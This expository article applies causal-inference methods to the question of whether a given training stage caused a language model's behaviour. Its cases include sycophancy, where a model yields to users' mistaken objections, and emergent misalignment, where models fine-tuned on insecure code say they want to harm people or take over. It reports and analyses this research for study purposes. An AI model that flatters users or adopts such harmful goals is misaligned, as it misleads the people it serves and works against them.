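# Estimating whether training caused a model's behaviour by comparing similar models or prompts

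## What it means to say that training caused a behaviour

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages. Its developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, producing a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network then learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, labelled to show which is better. When the finished model does something unwanted, people ask which of these stages, or which data within a stage, is responsible. Answering that requires knowing what the model would have done without that training, which nobody can observe in the finished model. Researchers estimate it from similar models with different training, or from how a single model handles similar texts and prompts. The statistical theory of causal inference gives the conditions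 under which such an estimate is credible.

Suppose a user asks a chat model a medical question, receives a correct answer and objects that it looks wrong, and the model backs down. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistakes sycophancy. The usual explanation is preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. People who compare answers tend to favour the one that agrees with them, so the model learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) defend a version of this explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, though they describe the earlier evidence for it as "mostly observational". In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that it is the main explanation. They measured sycophancy on three benchmarks in three models with public training recipes, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at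 each saved checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights at one point in training). The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

Whether that clears preference training depends on what the accusation was, and the accusation is less definite than it sounds.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland set out the framework that most of this work now uses, and credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit is anything that could receive a treatment or go without it. The outcome is what the researcher measures afterwards. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and the other is called the counterfactual.

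Under this definition, the claim "preference training made the model sycophantic" is incomplete. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so anyone making the claim has to specify what would have happened in place of preference training. Imbens and Rubin's *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* gives the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. Had she not enrolled, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and the effect of college depends on which. Similarly, the chat model's developer could have stopped after SFT, used the same computing power for more SFT, or run preference training with the flattering answers removed from the preferred responses. Each alternative defines a different effect, and there is no reason to expect the three to agree even in sign.

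The outcome needs to be specified with the same care, because a training stage can affect related behaviours differently. In Yang and colleagues' measurements of Tülu 3, the preference stage raised agreement with users' stated opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent, but lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pushback from 50.9 to 45.1 percent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already leaned towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim supporting it. But when the user objected to an answer the model had already given, the three base models that could be tested this way largely kept their answers, while every later checkpoint, starting with SFT, gave them up more often.

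Different measures of the same behaviour can lead to different conclusions about what training did. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preferences by more than the lead its original answer had. Yao and colleagues found that post-training (everything after the base model) makes that lead roughly two to twenty times as large. A post-trained model may therefore change its answers less often than its base model even when the claim shifts its preferences just as much. Researchers would then conclude that training reduced sycophancy if they counted changed answers, but not if they measured the shift in relative probability.

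Most studies report an average effect, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over units. This average can hide effects in opposite directions. For example, given 100 prompts that each contain a user's mistake, preference training might make the model newly agree with the user on 30, newly correct the user on 20, and behave as before on the rest. The average effect would be a 10-percentage-point rise in agreement, even though training reduced agreement on a fifth of the prompts. Holland warned that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about, however well one has estimated it.

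Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such variation. In their idealised account, preference training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Let p be the probability that the model agreed with the user's mistake before this training, let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers, and let m₀ be the average weight of the rest. The change in the probability of agreement on that prompt is then

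p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z is the average weight over all answers. Suppose agreeing answers carry twice the weight of correcting ones. On a prompt where the model used to agree half the time, agreement rises from 50 to 67 percent. On a prompt where it agreed 2 percent of the time, the same tilt in the reward takes it to about 4 percent. If the reward on some third prompt favours correction by the same factor, agreement there falls from 50 to 33 percent. So the size of the effect depends on how settled the model already was, and the sign depends on which answers the reward happens to favour on that prompt.

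So far the unit has shifted between a whole model and a single prompt, as it does in everyday talk about training. The table lists three possible units for the chat model.

| Unit | Treatment and its alternative | Outcome | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | A preference stage, against stopping after SFT | Rate of agreement across a benchmark | This run produced a more agreeable model than it would have without the stage |
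| Document | One preference pair in the training data, against leaving it out | Probability that the model gives to the winning answer in that pair | Training on a pair changes how the model handles that pair |
| Prompt | Training on examples of the prompt's kind, against none of that kind | Whether the model agrees with the user on that prompt | The model is more agreeable on this prompt because training covered its kind |

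A causal claim can be true at one level and false at another. If ten thousand preference pairs all teach the same lesson, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all of them would change the model a great deal. The amount of evidence also depends on the level. A thousand prompts can measure precisely how often one model agrees with its users, but they are only a single observation for a claim about training runs. Confidence intervals on a benchmark score usually reflect the number of prompts and don't measure how much the score would vary between runs.

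### The fundamental problem and ways round it

Holland used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit. In his example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and the school will never know how that pupil would have scored after a year of the standard one. He contrasted this with flicking a light switch, where people feel they know both outcomes. They know them only because they assume the light was not about to come on by itself. Every way round the problem similarly replaces the missing observation with an assumption that the data at hand cannot fully test.

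One such assumption is unit homogeneity, which holds that two units would respond alike, so one can receive the treatment and the other can show how the first would have behaved without it. A laboratory scientist makes this plausible by preparing two samples that look identical in every relevant respect. The equivalent here is a pair of models from the same recipe, one with the preference stage and one without, or a pair of equally difficult sycophancy prompts, one on a subject that the preference data covered and one on a subject it did not. Careful preparation makes homogeneity more credible but cannot prove it.

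Alternatively, a researcher can measure the same object twice, first without the treatment and then with it. This requires what Holland called temporal stability (the untreated outcome does not depend on when it is measured) and causal transience (the first condition and its measurement do not affect the second). Both are doubtful for people, and Imbens and Rubin count the same person at two times as two different units so that any such assumption must be made explicit. Both assumptions are much more plausible for saved checkpoints, because questioning a model does not change its weights and a stored checkpoint will behave next month as it does today, apart from random sampling of its answers. Yang and colleagues' before-and-after differences are therefore good estimates of what the preference stage added to three particular runs, relative to stopping after SFT, provided that the language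 models that graded the answers did so reliably.

Yang and colleagues' headline figure is that the SFT checkpoint already reaches at least 92 percent of the preference-trained model's score in every comparison. This ratio does not measure how much each stage changed the score. The minimum comes from Tülu 3 on opinion questions, where the SFT checkpoint scored 84.8 and the preference-trained model 92.0. Each question there offers two options and a score of 50 is neutral, so a model with no sycophancy would still reach more than half of the later score. The base model scored 72.1, so the two stages together added 19.9 points, of which preference training added 7.2, or a little over a third. This is the comparison least favourable to the paper's thesis, and in five of the nine comparisons preference training did not raise the score at all. The main conclusion therefore still holds, though it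 does not rest on the 92 percent figure.

Holland's remaining answer, which he called the statistical solution, is to estimate the average effect across units, since the effect on a single unit cannot be observed. If some units receive the treatment and others do not, the average effect can be estimated by the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. This works when the units' potential outcomes did not influence which of them received the treatment, and random assignment is the standard way to arrange that.

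Machine learning researchers, unlike education researchers, can reply that a training run is a computer program and can be repeated. In *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, Brady Neal points out that one can run a program, change the treatment in the code and run it again, and so observe both outcomes. His example is a neural network trained twice with everything fixed except the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. The difference in test error between the two runs is the causal effect for that unit, where the unit means everything held constant, including the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. By this reasoning, the developer of the sycophantic chat model could train it again without the preference stage and see whether it is still sycophantic.

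In principle that is right, so the fundamental problem for language models is more one of expense than of logic. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors and that developers make some design decisions at a scale where they can train only once. Repeating the preference stage from a saved SFT checkpoint costs far less than repeating the whole run, but it only helps with questions about that stage. Outsiders cannot rerun a recipe that its owner has not published. A rerun with the same seed gives the effect for that seed, which may be unrepresentative if the effect varies between seeds.

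### When groups are comparable

Comparing existing models instead of rerunning training can overstate the effect of preference training, because the models may also differ in other ways. Suppose that chat models on the market with preference training agree with users' mistakes 70 percent of the time and those without it 50 percent, an observed difference of 20 points. Suppose also that developers who want a pleasing product use preference training and fill their SFT data with warm, affirming conversations, and that their models would still have agreed 62 percent of the time without preference training. The effect of preference training on these models is then 8 points, and the other 12 come from the difference in SFT data.

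The two groups in this example are not exchangeable, meaning that they would not have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. The developer's wish for a pleasing product is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so the two are correlated beyond what the treatment's own effect would produce. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than unit homogeneity, because individual models may differ as long as the differences balance out between the groups. Random assignment achieves this on average. Without it, a researcher can try to adjust for confounders that have been recorded, but König and colleagues stress that the observed data alone cannot establish that exchangeability holds. The comparison also requires positivity, which means that both treatments occur among the units. If every chat model on the market had preference training, there would be no models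 without it to serve as a comparison group.

Exchangeable groups are not enough. When we write Y(1) and Y(0), we also assume that each unit has just two potential outcomes. This is the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which has two parts.

The first part, no interference, means that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. Imbens and Rubin use the example of two people with headaches, each of whom may or may not take an aspirin. If they share a room and one complains loudly until the pain goes, the other's headache depends on both decisions, so each person has four potential outcomes instead of two. If n units interfere freely, each has 2^n potential outcomes. Agricultural researchers have long left unfertilised strips between plots so that fertiliser from one does not leach into the next.

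Training runs can also interfere with each other, which matters for the sycophancy dispute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data in the recipes they studied, and that those models had undergone preference training. If the data passed on agreeable habits, then preference training of one model raised the sycophancy of another that had not yet reached its own preference stage. The checkpoint comparison would count this influence as an effect of SFT, which is correct if the question is what the SFT stage did in that run. But the count could be badly wrong if the question is whether models would be sycophantic had nobody ever used preference training, and no comparison of checkpoints within the three recipes can correct it.

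The second part of SUTVA is that the treatment comes in one version. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two tablets both labelled aspirin, one fresh and one too old to work properly. "Preference training" also covers different treatments. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on the answer pairs, SmolLM3 used a related method called APO, and all three used different data. The estimated effect of one version therefore can't be reported as the effect of preference training in general. A researcher can either treat the versions as separate treatments or redefine the treatment as a random draw from among them, which gives a vaguer conclusion.

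### Units that differ and units that interfere

Using one unit as a stand-in for another can go wrong in two ways. The stand-in may respond differently from the unit it represents, or the treatment may have reached the stand-in, so that it is no longer untreated. People often confuse these problems because both produce a misleading comparison between similar items.

Suppose the preference data covers medical questions but not legal ones, and training on it raises the chat model's agreement with medical mistakes from 40 to 60 percent, a true effect of 20 points. A researcher who has only the finished model uses legal questions as the untreated comparison. If the model agrees with legal mistakes 30 percent of the time with or without the preference data, the comparison gives 60 − 30 = 30 points. This is too high because unit homogeneity failed, as the model was already a little firmer about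 law. Suppose instead that the two subjects were perfectly matched, both at 40 percent before the preference stage, but what the model learned from the medical pairs also raised its agreement with legal mistakes to 55 percent. The comparison then gives 60 − 55 = 5 points, which is far too low despite the match.

Better matching helps when the subjects in the preference data already differed from those left out. Assigning many subjects at random to be in or out of the data also helps, because differences between subjects then average out. Neither method stops the effects of training on one group from spreading to the other, so neither removes the resulting error.

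The formula from Shapira and colleagues covers only differences in response. It assumes that the model's answers to each prompt change independently, so the effect of training can vary between prompts, but training on one prompt cannot affect the answers to another. Interference arises in an actual network because the same weights produce all the answers.

### The effect for one recipe, and four kinds of validity

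König and colleagues fit these ideas to model training by taking the recipe as their starting point. A training recipe, which they write ψ, is everything controllable about a run: architecture, data, optimiser, schedule and seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and y is an outcome. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ∅ stands for leaving the recipe as it is. Because the seeds belong to the recipe, the average E here covers only the variation that remains after everything controllable is fixed, such as rounding differences on parallel hardware. A claim about how a method behaves across seeds therefore concerns an average over many recipes, and so does a claim about preference training in general. Such an average need not match the effect in any one of them. Yao and colleagues supply a case in point: when the user merely objected,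 without giving a reason or another answer, DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer and made OLMo 2 more likely to.

The ideal experiment would train many models with and without the treatment and compare the averages. König and colleagues argue that every cheaper design relies on assumptions, and they group the ways those assumptions can fail under four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given a finite and noisy sample. Nine comparisons on three models, for example, leave a lot of room for chance. Internal validity concerns whether the estimate reflects a genuine causal effect, and confounding and interference both threaten it. External validity concerns whether a genuine effect for one training recipe holds for the recipe one cares about, for instance whether a result on models of 3 to 8 billion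 parameters carries over to a frontier chat model. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and outcome in the study are the ones in the question. It fails, for example, when a low rate of changed answers is taken as resistance to flattery but the model is only more confident in its answers.

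## Training matched models that differ in one respect

Suppose the developer of the sycophantic chat model can run the ideal experiment. The developer writes down the full training recipe, including easily forgotten details such as the number and order of training examples, then changes one component and holds the rest fixed. For example, the developer might remove from the preference data every pair in which the winning answer flatters the user. The two versions of the recipe are the arms of the experiment, as in a medical trial. In each arm, the developer trains several models that differ only in their seeds. All the models then answer the same prompts, and the developer scores the answers with one grading method. The difference between the arms' average scores is the estimated effect.

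The developer decides which runs get the full preference data, so this method avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between existing models. But changing exactly one component is difficult. If flattering pairs make up a tenth of the data, removing them also makes the dataset smaller and the preference stage shorter. The developer can replace them with new pairs or repeats of old ones, but then the models also differ in the replacement data. Similarly, adding data makes the preference stage longer, and removing other pairs to compensate introduces another difference.

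### Why one run per arm is not enough

Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. Write the score of a run as the average for its arm, μ, plus a deviation e that belongs to its seed. One treated run and one control run then differ by

(μ₁ − μ₀) + (e₁ − e₀).

The first bracket is the effect of the treatment, the second is the difference due to chance, and the researcher sees only their sum. If the treated model agrees with users' mistakes 6 points more often, the treatment may have added 6 points, or it may have had no effect and the models would have differed by 6 points anyway. With a single run per arm, the researcher cannot estimate how large e usually is, however many prompts the models answer.

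Researchers who cannot do more training runs sometimes check how much one trained model's answers vary. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety fine-tuning method, collected five rounds of answers to 50 prompts from the same trained model and found win rates within a few points of one another. *SHARD* acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. All five rounds came from one training run, so the check does not measure e.

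The random seed used in fine-tuning can substantially affect a model's safety behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed, and scored how often each model complied with harmful requests. The widest spread was for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers. Some of that spread came from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful than their base model in every case, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect. But a single run would not reliably show whether Dolly does more damage than another dataset if the two differ by a few points.

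### From one checkpoint to a training procedure

Thousands of papers reported on the behaviour of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and most of them studied the same few checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the artifact, one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. A finding about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. To let others check whether it does, they trained and released 25 BERT models that differed only in their initial weights and in the order of the training data.

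They also proposed the multi-bootstrap, a way to calculate the uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. The multi-bootstrap resamples both seeds and test examples. Given 25 models, each round draws 25 seeds with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, draws a new set of test examples in the same way, and calculates the average score. The spread of that average over many rounds reflects chance variation in both the seeds and the test examples, whereas the usual benchmark confidence interval reflects only the variation in test examples.

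The method needs a reasonable number of seeds. With only two seeds, half of the rounds would pick the same seed twice, and the estimated variance due to seeds would on average be half its true size. Training with 25 seeds was feasible because BERT is small. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that generate text. For each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, it added nine new training runs to the original, making ten per size. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds, but individual answers were much less consistent. At the end of training, agreement between two seeds of the same model was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.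 The estimated effect of treatment on the average score may therefore be steady across seeds, while the estimated effect on the answer to a particular question is not.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean on at least one task and sudden spikes in the training loss. A comparison between two of those ten runs, picked at random, would have had a 38 percent chance of including at least one outlier. Measures of gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, since they doubt that the models' actual bias differed so much. Better benchmarks would reduce the noise if they are right, but otherwise reducing it would require more runs.

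Estimates of seed variation from small models may be too high for large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far next-word probabilities diverge between models trained with different seeds. These probabilities converged again late in training for larger models, but never did for smaller ones. They also converged faster and more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words. A behaviour that depends on what the model says about an unusual subject could therefore vary more between seeds than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

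### Pairing the runs

A researcher with only a few runs can estimate the effect of training more precisely by pairing them. A paired design matches each treated run with a control run that shares something with it, usually the starting checkpoint. If a checkpoint is unusually agreeable, both models trained from it are likely to be unusually agreeable too, and subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the shared excess.

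Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across seeds, taken to be the same in both arms, and let ρ be the correlation between partners. The variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose the rate of agreement with users' mistakes has a standard deviation of 6 points and partners correlate at 0.8. The variance of the difference is then 2 × 36 × 0.2 = 14.4, and its standard deviation is 3.8 points. Without pairing, ρ is 0, so the variance is 72 and the standard deviation is 8.5 points. With five runs per arm, dividing by the square root of five gives standard errors of 1.7 points with pairing and 3.8 without. The 95 percent margins of error are about 4.7 and 8.8 points. An unpaired experiment would need 25 runs per arm to match the standard error of the five pairs.

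Pairing cancels out differences between starting checkpoints. If all ten runs begin from the same SFT checkpoint, there are no such differences to cancel. The scores will probably be closer together, but the result applies only to that checkpoint, since another might respond differently. Training each of five checkpoints both ways would support a claim about the procedure that produced them.

Two models that share only a seed are less closely matched than two that start from the same trained checkpoint. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in the same order, after slightly altering one of the two. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the pair end up at different solutions, in the sense that a model with weights halfway between them performed much worse than either. The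 same alterations had far less effect after the first 0.5 percent of training. Changing the dataset disturbs a run much more than changing one weight, so when two models train from scratch on different data, sharing initial weights may produce little or no correlation between them. The same seed may not give them the same data order either. PolyPythias's training software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so adding documents to one model's dataset would change its sequences throughout.

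Pretrained models are usually much more stable starting points. However, when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from the MultiBERTs release, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable on two language tasks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open text-generating model, on mathematics problems. They measured stability using the weights and the training loss, but two models can reach different solutions and still be equally sycophantic. The results are therefore a reason to estimate the correlation from the pairs themselves, but they don't show that it is zero.

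Sharing seeds between arms can even make a comparison worse, though it helped modestly in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026). The paper reports results for GPT-2, a small text generator from 2019, after fine-tuning on four versions of a dataset about verbs and the sentence patterns they take. All four arms used the same five seeds. The score for how far the model's preference between sentence patterns had moved rose by 0.73 on average in an arm that amplified the evidence for one pattern, fell by 0.43 in an arm that weakened it, and hardly changed in a control arm. The published scores for each seed in the amplified and control arms correlate at about 0.55, so pairing them by seed lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 0.079 to 0.061.

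The amplified and weakened arms, however, correlate at −0.97. The seeds that gave the largest rise in one arm gave the largest fall in the other, perhaps because fine-tuning has a stronger effect with some data orders. The within-pair difference between these two arms has a standard deviation of 0.12, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 0.087. Sellam and colleagues considered it safe to assume independence when the correlation is unknown, because seeds are unlikely to produce a negative one, but they apparently did here, based on only five seeds. The effects are so large that the conclusions still hold, but assuming independence could have made a smaller effect in the same design look more certain than it was.

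### How the control decides what is learned

However precise an experiment is, it only measures the effect of what differs between the trained model and its control. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, for example, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on the narrow task of writing code with security holes made it behave badly on questions unrelated to code. The model said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although no training example contained anything of the kind.

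According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code. It did not arise when the training answers contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The models trained on these two kinds of answers and the model before fine-tuning are three possible controls.

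| Control | What differs from training on insecure code | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | The whole of the extra training | The effect of the dataset together with anything that fine-tuning does in general |
| Secure code | Whether the code has security holes | The effect of the holes, given that the model trains on code |
| Insecure code for teaching | The reason for wanting the code | The effect of supplying such code without a legitimate reason |

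The first comparison alone would overstate the effect of the insecure code, because fine-tuning on harmless data also tends to weaken a model's safety training, as the Dolly result shows. Comparing with the secure-code arm removes that general effect, so one can attribute the misalignment to the security holes. The teaching arm's training answers also contain insecure code, so learning to write such code cannot be sufficient to make the model misaligned. Something about supplying it to a user who had no reason to want it must contribute.

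That something can be interpreted in more than one way. The natural interpretation is that the model learns from the plain insecure examples, but not from the teaching examples, that it is the kind of assistant that harms users. But the teaching requests might also tie the bad behaviour to their own wording, so that it doesn't appear when the test questions lack that wording. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites evidence that makes this second interpretation worth considering. It comes from inoculation prompting, a related technique that changes the training data to suppress an unwanted behaviour. In GPT-4.1-mini, the technique reduced emergent misalignment from about 20 to about 3 percent, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. Distinguishing the two interpretations would require testing the teaching arm with prompts that resemble its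 training requests as well as with ordinary ones.

### Replications and objections

Schreiber and Goldstein also object to how the original study measured the outcome. Its headline rate of about 20 percent misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing results because they found the answers interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the effect, because it favours those on which the treated model happened to do worst.

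Their own experiment uses the secure-code control throughout. They trained each model for one pass over 5,400 code examples, either insecure or secure, and then had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, with misalignment up by 13.4 percentage points on these prompts and by 23.1 on a deception benchmark, so the eight questions did not create it. Of 12 open models, trained with two seeds per arm, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds, and three others showed one on a single seed.

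Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal. That seems right, but their count of two models in twelve is an unreliable measure of how common it is. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because its score gap was 2.06 on one seed but only 0.99, which was not significant, on the other. Qwen3-235B counts as consistent with gaps of 1.02 and 1.21, although its average gap was smaller, about 1.1 against 1.5 for Llama. All five models with any significant result had positive gaps on both seeds. The tests also treat the completions from a single pair of models as the sample, so they measure the precision of the result for that pair but not the variation between seeds, and two seeds are too few to estimate that variation well. It is safer to say that the effect was large in DeepSeek-V3.1, moderate in several other models and near zero in the smallest. This pattern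 also makes it doubtful that results from small-scale experiments apply to larger models.

The other main objection is that the misalignment comes from training too long. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and looked for the last one at which the insecure arm was not significantly worse than the secure arm. By that point the models had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps. The effect of insecure code therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, including the length of training, and a short fine-tuning run may show no effect.

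However, "not significantly worse" is a weaker finding than "unaffected", and under adversarial prompts the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Stopping early also failed on another dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none could retain 90 percent of task performance while avoiding misalignment. Overtraining therefore explains little of this result, though it explains a good part of the insecure-code result. Medical advice is also closer in content than insecure code to the test questions about harm, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself.

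Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less coherent, which complicates the comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and several fine-tuning datasets. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. When that share falls a lot, the misalignment rate, which counts only coherent answers, describes a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. For example, the control arm might give 100 answers, all coherent and 10 of them misaligned, while the treated arm gives 100 answers, of which 73 are coherent and 15 of those 73 are misaligned. The reported rates would be 10 and 21 percent. But any of the 27 discarded answers might have been misaligned if it had been coherent, so the treated rate could be anywhere from 15 to 42 percent. Discarding answers that training made incoherent can therefore bias the comparison,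 even if the two arms were comparable when training began.

Results on the same benchmark also depend on which outcome is measured. Deception increased in all eight models, including Gemma 4-31B, whose overall shift towards misalignment was among the smallest. An experimenter who measured only the overall score would have judged that model resistant to misalignment and missed the increase in deception.

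### Removing text from pretraining

Most pretraining experiments are too expensive to repeat, unlike fine-tuning experiments, and researchers must also decide what to put in place of the text they remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons if its training data contained no text on the subject. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the final stage. A weaker version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents if a trained classifier labelled them harmless, and so removed 4.96 percent.

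The filtered models performed at about chance level on questions that required them to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The filter's effect persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text. The filtered models could still readily use the same kind of information when it appeared in the prompt. The filter therefore reduced the knowledge stored in the weights, but the models could still reason about the subject.

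O'Brien and colleagues matched the total number of training tokens across models, so the filtered models saw some text more than once. In the weaker version, they filled the gap in the final stage with documents that had triggered the blocklist but passed the classifier, to keep the share of scientific text similar. But a blocklist that catches a twelfth of all documents must also remove a lot of harmless biology, so a filtered model might do badly on the test because it knows less biology in general. To check for this, they tested the models separately on high-school and college biology, along with general knowledge and common sense, and found no apparent loss outside the target area.

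Each filter setting has only one pretrained model, so the error bars in the tampering experiments show variation between repeated attacks on the same models, not between pretraining runs. I would not give this much weight here, because two filtered models show the effect, performance on one test falls to chance level, and training a model without any text about a subject would obviously make it worse at questions on that subject.

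### Adding text about AI to pretraining

The link between training text and outcome is less direct when the outcome is a disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data is full of stories and discussions about AI systems that behave badly. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing such a situation and offering two options. They generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions, which were drawn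 from articles, and held back the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Total tokens | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 550 billion | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 550 billion, some repeated | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 555.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 555.5 billion | 9% | 6% |

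The main result is the fall from 45 to 9 percent, but the two models behind it differ in several ways. The second was trained on 5.5 billion more tokens, which other language models generated, and adding them changed the order of the rest of the training data. The two models with added documents make a better comparison because they had the same number of extra tokens, in the same kinds of document, about the same situations. The main difference was what the AI in the story did. The gap between these models is 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. No synthetic documents covered the textbook questions, so memorising answers cannot fully explain the gap there.

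The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker. Adding misaligned-AI documents raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook ones. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50 percent. The model trained with the misaligned documents scored 51 percent, which shows no real preference. The filtered model gives stronger support, since its rates were 14 and 18 points below the ordinary model's. But its filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data, probably far more than stories about dangerous AI could account for, and the flagged text was replaced with repeats of the rest. The lower rate could come from removing bad examples, removing AI as a subject, or changing the mix of topics in some other way.

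Each of these models was also trained only once, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, and the published error bars cover only variation across eight wordings of the prompt. Tice and colleagues cite PolyPythias as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but that evidence is about average accuracy in models less than a tenth of the size, and the same experiments produced two outlying runs and noisy measures of bias. If the misalignment rate had a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, as in the pairing example, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. A gap of 36 points would be more than four times that, a gap of 14 would be inconclusive, and a gap of 6 could easily come from the choice of seeds alone.

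In another set of models from the same study, the synthetic documents appeared only in the last tenth of base-model training. These models started from the same checkpoint as the ordinary model. The base models' misalignment rates changed in the expected directions, and by more than when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. A lucky seed or a reshuffled main corpus is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole effect of the aligned documents.

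The models ranked differently after post-training, even though all of them went through the same SFT and DPO stages. The model trained on the aligned documents from the start kept its advantage. When the system prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on the misaligned documents now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Each arm was run only once, so the change could also be due to chance. If their suggestion is correct, the same documents make a base model slightly worse and the finished chat model better, so the sign of the effect depends on whether it is measured before or after post-training.

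## Smaller models and fine-tuning as substitutes for the full experiment

Researchers can rarely afford the full experiment on a large model, so they usually use a cheaper substitute, called a proxy. König and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The experimenter can train a smaller model. They can apply a cheaper treatment, for example fine-tuning a finished model on some documents instead of adding them to its pretraining data. Or they can measure an outcome that is cheaper to assess than the model's behaviour, such as its loss (how badly it predicts text it did not train on).

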